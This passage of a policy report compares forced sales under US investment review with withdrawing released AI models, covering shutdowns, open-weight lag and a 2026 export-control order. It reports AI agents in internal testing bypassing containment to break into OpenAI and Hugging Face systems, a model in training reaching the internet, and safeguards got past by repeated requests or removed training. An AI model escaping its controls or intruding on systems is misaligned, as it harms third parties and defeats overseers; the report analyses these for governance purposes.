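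China had leverage that an American court would not have had over Suirui, because in March, a month before the order, it had barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. A government that can keep a company's founders from leaving can put pressure on a deal between foreign companies, even if it has no authority where those companies are registered.

Reversing the deal also affected users. Manus is deleting data they generated after 29 December 2025 and told those affected to make backups, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The deal was announced around that date, so the deletion is probably meant to remove whatever Manus collected under Meta's ownership. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had to act "to comply with regulatory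 requirements in specific parts of the world".

It is unclear whether Meta has removed Manus's technology from its products or kept any of its code. Meta's engineers had several months to learn how the agent works. China wanted to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent, but Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it, so undoing the purchase made Manus independent of Meta without bringing it back to China.

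## Does the threat of later review make parties file first?

Forcing a buyer to sell a company cannot recover what the buyer has already copied, so CFIUS would rather learn of a risky deal before it closes. Filing is voluntary for most buyers, and the government relies partly on the threat of a forced sale to persuade them to file. According to the Congressional Research Service, a former Deputy Treasury Secretary and other former officials have described this incentive to Congress: a buyer who does not file leaves the deal "open to executive branch scrutiny permanently". The threat probably persuades some buyers, but it is least effective against those who want a company for its secrets, who are the buyers CFIUS has most reason to worry about.

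### The cost of filing against the risk of silence

A buyer who cares only about money should file if

F < p × L

Here F is the cost of filing, p is the chance that the government later forces a sale if the buyer doesn't file, and L is the loss from that sale. The formula assumes that filing brings clearance and safe harbor, as it does for most deals but not the most dangerous ones.

The official fee is a small part of F. It applies only to notices, and CFIUS's *Final Rule Establishing Filing Fees* sets it by the value of the deal:

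| Value of the deal | Fee |
|---|---|
| Under $500,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 to under $5 million | $750 |
| $5 million to under $50 million | $7,500 |
| $50 million to under $250 million | $75,000 |
| $250 million to under $750 million | $150,000 |
| $750 million and above | $300,000 |

The filing fee never exceeds 0.15 percent of the deal's price, but preparing the notice usually costs much more. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for notices*, the parties must list every classified government contract the American business has held in the past five years, hand over its cybersecurity plan, and trace the buyer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. If that parent is a public company, they must name each shareholder who owns more than 5 percent.

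Parties that file also have to wait. About 55 percent of notices went to an investigation in 2025, and Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026) gives a median of 91 days for investigations, not counting the shutdowns. CFIUS adopted mitigation measures or conditions for about 12 percent of notices.

Suppose the lens maker pays $20 million for the Ohio camera firm. All the numbers in this example are invented except the filing fee and the 12 percent below.

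| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Official fee | $7,500 |
| Lawyers and staff time | $150,000 |
| Three months' delay | $100,000 |
| 12 percent chance of conditions costing $500,000 | $60,000 |
| **Cost of filing (F)** | **$317,500** |
| Drop in price in a forced sale | $6,000,000 |
| Legal costs and disruption | $1,000,000 |
| **Loss from a forced sale (L)** | **$7,000,000** |

The lens maker should file only if it puts p, the chance of a forced sale, above F divided by L, or about 4.5 percent. Not filing costs it an average of $70,000 if p is 1 percent and $700,000 if p is 10 percent.

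A declaration, the short form, is cheaper and quicker. But in 2025 CFIUS responded to 26 percent of declarations by asking for a full notice, and the parties then have to pay for both. If a declaration costs the lens maker $73,000 in work and delay (also an invented figure), the expected cost, including a possible full notice, is about $155,000, and the break-even chance falls to 2.2 percent.

The lens maker can't look up the true value of p. In 2025 CFIUS requested a filing for fewer than one in 200 of the potentially reviewable deals it identified, and much has to happen between a request and a forced sale. The risk adds up because an unfiled deal stays open to review for years. Even so, p is probably far below 4.5 percent for an ordinary purchase, so a sensible buyer would not file. A buyer who knows that the target supplies the Air Force should expect a much higher p. If buyers judge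 this well, the threat of review leads them to file the deals CFIUS wants to see and not those it has no interest in, such as the purchase of a bakery.

L is also harder to estimate than it looks in the table. HieFo's owners sold for far more than they had paid for the EMCORE assets, but they lost whatever the business would have earned them later, which could be a lot in a booming market.

### Do the 2025 figures show that the threat works?

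Parties made 347 filings in 2025, or almost 39 for each of the nine that CFIUS requested for unfiled deals. Nobody outside CFIUS knows its detection rate, so the ratio could be high because most parties with something to fear file without being asked, or because CFIUS misses most of those that don't.

The 347 also overstates the number of deals. According to CFIUS, parties withdrew and refiled 37 notices within the year. CFIUS asked for a full notice after 36 declarations, so many of those deals probably count twice as well. Subtracting both groups leaves about 274 deals, or 30 for each request.

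Some parties had to file. At least 51 of the declarations in 2025 were mandatory, and the law firm Pillsbury puts the 2024 figure at 36. Other declarations rose only from 80 to 89, and notices fell by two. Mandatory declarations therefore account for about two-thirds of the growth in total filings, so that growth is poor evidence that more buyers feared a later review.

Private contracts also lead parties to file. A seller may want clearance before closing to avoid being drawn into a later dispute, and a bank may refuse to lend against a company that its owner could be forced to sell. The parties can make CFIUS clearance a condition of closing, a practice that a commenter mentions in the Federal Register (2024). These demands are largely an effect of the threat of later review, since a bank that insists on clearance because it fears a forced sale is passing the government's threat on to the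 buyer.

Filings by country give mixed evidence. Chinese investors, who face the highest risk of a forced sale, filed 33 notices but only five declarations, which fits the idea that buyers with more to lose pay for the fuller review. (Some of the 33 were refilings, and Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had more distinct deals.) But Japanese investors filed 18 declarations and 23 notices, although no President has undone a completed Japanese purchase. Some of them presumably had to file, because Japan led all countries in deals for critical technology companies. The rest may be careful or have careful lenders. Fear of a forced sale doesn't explain much of the Japanese filing.

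The Treasury centralized its search for unfiled deals in 2020, and declarations, the short form of filing, rose from 94 in 2019 to 164 in 2021. Stricter enforcement may have contributed, but the Treasury also opened declarations to all covered deals in February 2020, and 2021 was a boom year for mergers. Declarations then fell to 109 in 2023 while the search continued.

A better test would compare voluntary filings by similar buyers before and after a shock such as the Jupiter order of July 2025. CFIUS's annual reports don't allow this, because they don't separate voluntary from mandatory notices or cover comparable deals whose parties didn't file. The law firm Cooley has published figures on 50 inquiries it handled between 2020 and 2024. All 50 concern unfiled deals, so the figures help show where the threat fails but can't show how many other parties it persuaded to file.

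### Where the threat fails

Some buyers want access and don't much care about resale value. Suppose the lens maker wants the Ohio firm's design files, which are worth $10 million to it, and expects CFIUS to block its access to them if it files. Filing now costs $10.3 million, including the lost design files, while a forced sale still costs only $7 million. The break-even chance is above 100 percent, so the lens maker would do better to not file and copy the designs in the first week, even if it were certain that the government would force a sale in three years.

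To fix this, the government would have to make L much larger, for example with heavy fines, or find the deal before the copying starts. Raising p can't fix it, and neither can a faster court case once the files have been copied. It is unknown whether any of the buyers in the published cases reasoned this way.

A buyer can lower p by concealing its ownership, for example by holding its stake through several companies or a fund whose investors are hard to trace. Cooley's *CFIUS Non-Notified Transaction Enforcement* (2025) reports that a few of the inquiries concerned American investors, because nationality is often unclear from public information. Filing would require a buyer to reveal its owners, so the buyers with the most to hide have an extra reason not to file.

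Delay can weaken the threat of review even when the parties conceal nothing. Only 24 percent of the CFIUS inquiries in Cooley's data arrived within six months of closing, and 39 percent arrived more than two and a half years after it. A fund that plans to sell its stake within two years may reasonably hope to do so before CFIUS asks about the deal.

For small deals, filing can cost too much relative to what the buyer could lose. An investor who puts $400,000 into a start-up pays no official fee, but if a full notice costs $100,000 in legal work (again an invented figure), filing makes sense only if the chance of losing the whole stake is above 25 percent. Yet small deals do attract attention: of Cooley's 50 inquiries, 23 concerned deals of $5 million or less, including two of about $200,000 or less. Suirui reportedly thought its $7.5 million purchase of Jupiter was too small to report, though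 the official fee would have been only $7,500.

Some parties never weigh the threat of later review because they don't know that the law covers them. Cooley writes that parties often don't understand how CFIUS would determine an investor's nationality, which can depend on who controls the investor and where its main place of business is. They also can't assume that CFIUS will ignore a company outside the law's sensitive categories. In 58 percent of the inquiries, Cooley concluded that the business did not deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The company's industry is a better clue, since about three-quarters of the inquiries concerned life sciences, software, semiconductors or AI.

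Many of these parties were probably right not to file. Only three of the 50 inquiries led to a filing, compared with roughly one in seven nationally. Cooley mostly advises on venture investments, in which a foreign investor often gets a small stake and few rights, so CFIUS may have had no authority over many of these deals.

### Making some filings mandatory

When filing is voluntary, a buyer who doesn't file breaks no rule and risks only the review itself. In 2018, Congress passed FIRRMA, which made filing mandatory for some deals. A buyer who skips a mandatory filing now risks a fine even if the deal turns out to be harmless. With q as the chance of a fine and P as its size, the rule becomes to file if F < p × L + q × P.

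Before December 2024, the maximum fine for missing a mandatory filing was $250,000 or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. The $250,000 figure is now $5 million, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Increasing CFIUS Penalties and Expanding Enforcement Powers*. This raises the maximum only for deals worth less than $5 million. The maximum for a $20 million purchase is still $20 million, but the investor with the $400,000 stake used to risk at most $400,000 and now risks up to $5 million. If that investor is required to file, a 2 percent chance of the maximum fine is an expected loss of $100,000, the same as the cost of a notice.

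Most violators would pay less than the maximum, or nothing. The Treasury said in the Federal Register that CFIUS would still weigh aggravating and mitigating factors, and that a violation would not always lead to a fine. It argued that a higher ceiling would better "deter future violations", and that the value of a small deal was too low a cap. It based this on its experience with hundreds of reviews a year and more than 200 mitigation agreements, but gave no figures on how parties respond to fines.

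In 2025, CFIUS made two formal findings that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. It disclosed no fines for the year, although Pillsbury cautions that this doesn't mean there were none. Other parties reported possible failures of their own, some of which CFIUS was still investigating. These reports suggest that at least some companies take the duty seriously once they discover a mistake. Comparing the two findings with the at least 51 mandatory declarations gives little indication of how many parties ignore the duty, because CFIUS can count only the missing declarations it finds.

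A filing duty helps with small deals and with investors who would otherwise skip filing because p is low. It does less to prevent concealment. A buyer willing to hide its owners from CFIUS may also be willing to risk a fine, especially if its assets are abroad. Parties who don't know the law covers them can still miss a mandatory filing.

### Investors' objection to exposure without end

Investors complain that they can never be sure CFIUS is done with an unfiled deal. CFIUS sends the parties no letter when it finishes an inquiry, so they can't assure a new investor or customer that the matter is closed. Cooley calls this a "sword of Damocles" and says that a final answer would top many companies' wish lists. In five of Cooley's 50 cases, CFIUS came back with more questions after more than six months of silence.

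This burdens honest companies as well as evasive ones. A start-up that took a small foreign investment in 2021 may find it harder to raise money in 2026 because of an inquiry that led to no action. The three-year rule helps only a little because it just limits who can open a review, and the Treasury Secretary always can.

The government's basic reply is that the parties can end the exposure themselves by filing. Even a party already under inquiry can file a notice and get a written decision, so Cooley exaggerates when it says the threat lasts "in perpetuity". Filing is a good answer for a $20 million takeover but a poor one for a $200,000 investment, because the legal work could cost a large part of the smaller stake. The Treasury's Known Investor Pilot Program has begun to make filing easier for some repeat investors by collecting information about them before they file, but it is meant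 for investors from allied and partner countries.

When the Treasury proposed the 2024 rule, one commenter objected that it would deter foreign investment. The Treasury replied that the United States has a longstanding open investment policy, that CFIUS looks only at national security, and that the rule did not bring any new deals under its authority. All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about time, because investors could accept CFIUS's authority over these deals and still ask it to decide within five years.

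A better argument against a deadline is that it would reward concealment. If the power to review expired after five years, a buyer that hid its ownership for that long would be safe from review, while an open one would probably face questions in the first year. The government also learns some facts late even when nobody hid them, as with the Ohio firm's military contract.

### How Britain limits the exposure

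The United Kingdom has tried to meet both concerns. Its National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, requires buyers to notify the government before they take more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company in certain sensitive sectors. The duty initially covered 17 sectors, including defense, energy and artificial intelligence. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

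If a buyer completes such a deal without approval, the deal is void and the buyer never legally acquires the shares. The buyer can also be fined up to £10 million or 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to five years. In the United States, a buyer who misses a mandatory filing may be fined but still owns the company unless the government forces it to sell.

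Under the British rule, a deal that needed approval and didn't get it is void even if the government never finds it. A bank's lawyers may discover years later that the borrower never owned the company it pledged as security, and a seller may discover that it still owns a business it thought it had sold. Both have a strong reason to check before closing, and their checks should catch many careless buyers. The Act lets a party who made an honest mistake ask for approval afterwards. The rule would have little effect on a buyer who only wants access to the design files for a week, because the buyer can still get the passwords through a void deal.

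For deals outside the mandatory group, ministers can start a review up to five years after closing, but they must do so within six months of learning about the deal. The buyer can therefore shorten its exposure by making sure the government knows. If the buyer had to notify the government of the deal and didn't, the five-year limit doesn't apply, though ministers must still act within six months of finding out. So a buyer can't escape review by hiding a deal until the deadline passes if the deal is in a sensitive sector, but it can in other sectors, where Britain has accepted that risk in exchange for certainty.

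Under the five-year limit, the lens maker deal that closed in June 2021 would have been immune from review from July 2026, whatever contracts the Ohio firm later won. The six-month limit would have mattered more for Jupiter. CFIUS knew about that purchase by 27 March 2024 at the latest, so the British deadline would have required it to open a formal review by late September. It actually opened one the following April. The deadline would probably have made CFIUS start at least six months sooner, though it might instead have lost the power to review the deal.

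## What can be taken back after an AI model is released?

A forced sale is slow, but there is still a company to sell. Whether a released AI model can be taken back depends on who holds its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off in minutes, but it cannot get the weights back once it has published them.

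### Three forms of release

A developer can let only users it has chosen send requests to a model. It can open a hosted model to the public, through an app or an interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. In both cases the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. The developer can also publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately.

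A model can pass through more than one of these forms. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai released the weights after testing with those partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company could have cancelled the release of the weights at any time in those two weeks, but it acknowledged that after publication it would have no control over how people used or modified the model.

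### Switching off a hosted model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early account of how a developer could roll back a model it had already released. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can refuse requests, block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove a feature such as web browsing, forbid certain uses, or shut down the whole model.

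A company can also combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, which unexpectedly makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Someone then uses such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on a pre-approved list, such as emergency services. Tests before release would probably have missed this danger, because it came from what users built around the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also takes this approach and stresses that developers need constant monitoring and thresholds for acting.

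A shutdown can be very fast. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 model for all users in June 2026, the same evening the US government issued an order that reportedly gave it as little as ninety minutes to comply. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop its research models from producing more output within 35 seconds of a stop order. That figure covers research work, and a public service may well take longer to stop.

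Noticing a problem and deciding to act can take far longer than shutting the model down. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company may hesitate for fear of losing revenue, damaging its reputation, facing legal claims or losing customers to a less careful competitor. They propose setting the triggers for acting in advance and making some of them automatic. They also want companies to state in customer contracts that they may restrict the model.

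OpenAI's current promises follow a similar outline. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents, which covers detection, investigation, mitigation and reporting to outside bodies. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, response teams assess an incident's cause and scope and take "containment actions". That phrase could mean anything from closing one account to withdrawing the model.

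OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework deals mainly with what must happen before deployment. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, OpenAI says it will delay deployment or add safeguards until the risk is lower, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The April 2025 version tracks risks that are, among other things, what OpenAI calls "instantaneous or irremediable", and a shutdown would do little about such harm. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the document by August 2026.

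### What a clean shutdown leaves behind

Suppose the Ohio camera firm uses a hosted model to write the software for its cameras, and the provider withdraws the model a year later. The cameras keep running that software, including its mistakes. If a criminal used the same model to write an attack program, that program keeps working until someone fixes the flaws it exploits and users install the fixes.

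Knowledge gained from a model also remains after the model is withdrawn. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Switching the models off would not erase knowledge of those flaws, undo a theft or repair a damaged network.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove what other models have learned from its outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. This may pass on some abilities much better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is so far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. However, outsiders can rarely check what a developer used as training data.

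A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can run the model without the provider's filters, even after the provider has shut it down. In a second hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to find ways around the safeguards on a rival company's stronger model, and the rival has to take its product off the market. OpenAI has strengthened the protection and encryption of its weights for more capable models, according to Help Net Security. Such measures have to prevent the theft, because afterwards the provider is in much the same position as if it had published the weights, except that fewer people have them.

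Withdrawing a model can also harm the customers who depend on it. If other companies have built the model into their products, shutting it down can break those products, and in some industries people could die as a result. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either by then. Delay makes withdrawal more expensive, just as it made separating the merged Illinois hospitals more expensive, which the FTC decided not to do.

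Customers may respond to that risk by choosing open-weight models, which would make later withdrawals harder because no government or developer could switch those models off. A business that has lost a hosted model overnight has a good reason to make that choice. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as one benefit of open-weight models that providers can't change or discontinue them.

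### Why nobody can recall published weights

O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". Monitoring use, banning users and withdrawing the model all require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up when it publishes the weights. The developer can take down its download page, and companies that host the model for others may agree to drop it, but neither step affects the copies people have already saved.

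Pressure on hosting companies could still reduce use of the best open-weight models while they are too large for a home computer. But models with the same abilities may soon run on one. The research institute Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best existing systems within a year (*Open-weight models*).

Training a model to decline harmful requests isn't a lasting safeguard either, because people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. UK AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When the model occasionally declined one of their cyber tasks, they got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

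In August 2026, researchers at Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. If the attackers ran those agents on their own copies of an open-weight model, no provider could have cut them off by closing an account.

Published weights can also become more dangerous later. According to Z.ai's description of its model, *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. That training more than doubled the scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and the company had not expected cyber skills to develop so fast. GLM-5.2 came out in June, only two months before GLM-5.3 was announced. A government tester could have judged GLM-5.2 accurately that month and still badly underestimated what a skilled team could soon make of it. Most people who downloaded GLM-5.2 don't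 have Z.ai's engineers or computers, so this risk comes mainly from well-equipped groups.

Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails stopped American models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different defenders. A software company with its own security team can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may wait months for a supplier to adopt it.

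### How long does withholding a capability help?

A developer can restrict a dangerous capability to a hosted service or withdraw it, but another developer may publish the weights of a model with the same capability some months later. Anyone the first developer has shut out can then use that model. Researchers estimate the lag between closed models, whose weights are private, and open-weight models by finding when closed models first matched the current best open-weight model's score.

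In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at three months. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave a range of four to eight months, based on outside data.

Cyber skills are more relevant to a security review. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

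In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own cyber index to estimate that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two institutes used different tests, so their figures don't show that the lag has started to grow again.

The real lag may be longer than these numbers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two. The private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where the models may perform worse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

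The gap looks much smaller in Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. The size of the gap evidently depends a lot on which skill the test measures.

Past lags between closed and open-weight models may also be a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber skills that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those gains.

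A lag of several months is still useful, because defenders with access to the best hosted models can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. But a fix protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before they reached users. Defenders can therefore lose some of the time they gained if updates go out slowly.

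Withdrawing a hosted model achieves much less if the decision comes late. Since 2020, every presidential order to undo a completed deal has come about 18 months or more after closing. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months, a government that took that long to order a hosted model off the market would be acting about a year after similar open-weight models became available. The open-weight models would probably be cheaper too. At list prices, one of UK AISI's long test runs cost about $85 on Anthropic's older Opus models, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

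This calculation uses a fixed lag, but withholding a model could lengthen it. If open-weight developers rely partly on distillation, limiting access to a model leaves them fewer of its answers to train on. That would be a point in favor of limited access, though the time gained is unknown.

### Harm before release

A model can do damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models, mainly one it had built only for internal research. Running as agents, the models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A government review that starts when a developer releases a model, or asks permission to, would not have covered these tests.

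Hugging Face repaired much of the damage. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. New credentials keep an intruder out, but the company can't take back anything the intruder has already read.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, and published its technical report on 26 August. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). For events outside that week, the public has to rely largely on the companies' own disclosures.

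OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to an earlier stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before outsiders can use it. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

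OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July to see whether its new monitoring would have helped. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would apparently have given staff time to respond. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail.

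In a real incident in September, a model in training reached the live internet. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The quick alert limited how long the model could act unobserved, but it came after the model had reached the internet.

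The times in the table below start when the developer has noticed a problem and decided to act.

| Form of release | What the developer can stop | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (internal testing and use) | All further activity by the model | Seconds to minutes | Harm to outsiders, and anything the model copied or changed |
| Limited access | Use by one customer or by all of them | Minutes | Harm already done, outputs, any stolen weights, and disruption for a small group of known customers |
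| Public hosted access | Use by one account, one feature or the whole service | Minutes for a full shutdown | The same, plus models that others trained on the outputs and disruption for many more customers |
| Open weights | Only its own downloads and hosted service | Minutes for those, never for existing copies | Every downloaded copy, including versions without safeguards, and all harm and outputs from them |

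## What can governments now do before and after a model's release?

A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but a government needs legal authority to force the developer to do so. In June 2026, the US government used export-control law to do this, three days after Anthropic released two new models. It has also set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Since August, the European Union has had a written power to have models withdrawn.

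### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg reporting carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg also reported that the letter threatened criminal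 charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

The letter let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone that evening. Mondaq notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship, so it may be able to obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The shutdown worked only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights.

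Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The government imposed the export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

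In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of assessment.

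Anthropic obeyed but called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The software flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council.

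The company also objected to the standard behind the order. It doubts that any developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and argues that if one narrow bypass is enough reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, nobody could release a new one.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but the outside experts' agreement makes it more credible. The comparison with other models suggests that the demonstration itself gave attackers little they didn't already have. Someone might still have been able to extend the bypass to more dangerous tasks, although Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a bypass that worked broadly. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or a mistake.

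### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, he lifted it for both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

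In return, Lutnick wrote, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them. It trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

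Like a CFIUS mitigation agreement, these terms let a product stay on the market under conditions. CFIUS also negotiates its agreements privately, but a statute sets out when it may impose them. The Atlantic Council complains that the Fable 5 terms give the next company no clear guidance on what it would have to promise.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a license for a particular item. BIS has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia. Kessler told Congress that these letters, unlike license decisions, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

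Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the government require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

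Both grounds require an export or a transfer, and a chat with a hosted model is probably neither, because the user gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, so at least some lawmakers seem to think it has none now.

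The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but under the regulations, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export. It is hard to see why the chance of copying a model through its answers should make access to the model an export.

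The letter also covered far more people than the rule it cited, Section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries. Under the letter, a Canadian accountant needed the same license as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on military-intelligence grounds "without precedent". In an 18 June letter to the department (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)), members of Congress called the action a significant new use of export-control powers.

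Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

The government would have a stronger legal case for controlling a model's weights than for controlling access to the model, because giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing the technology. But export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. If that exemption covers weights, export law is most useful against an open-weight release in the days before publication and may not apply afterwards.

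The procedure included far fewer protections than the court required of CFIUS in *Ralls*, where the owner was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. It is uncertain whether a license requirement takes property in the sense *Ralls* dealt with. Speed is also part of the appeal for a government, because an order that arrives three days after release can prevent harm that a CFIUS-style review, which has taken 18 months or more, could not.

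### Thirty days of access before release

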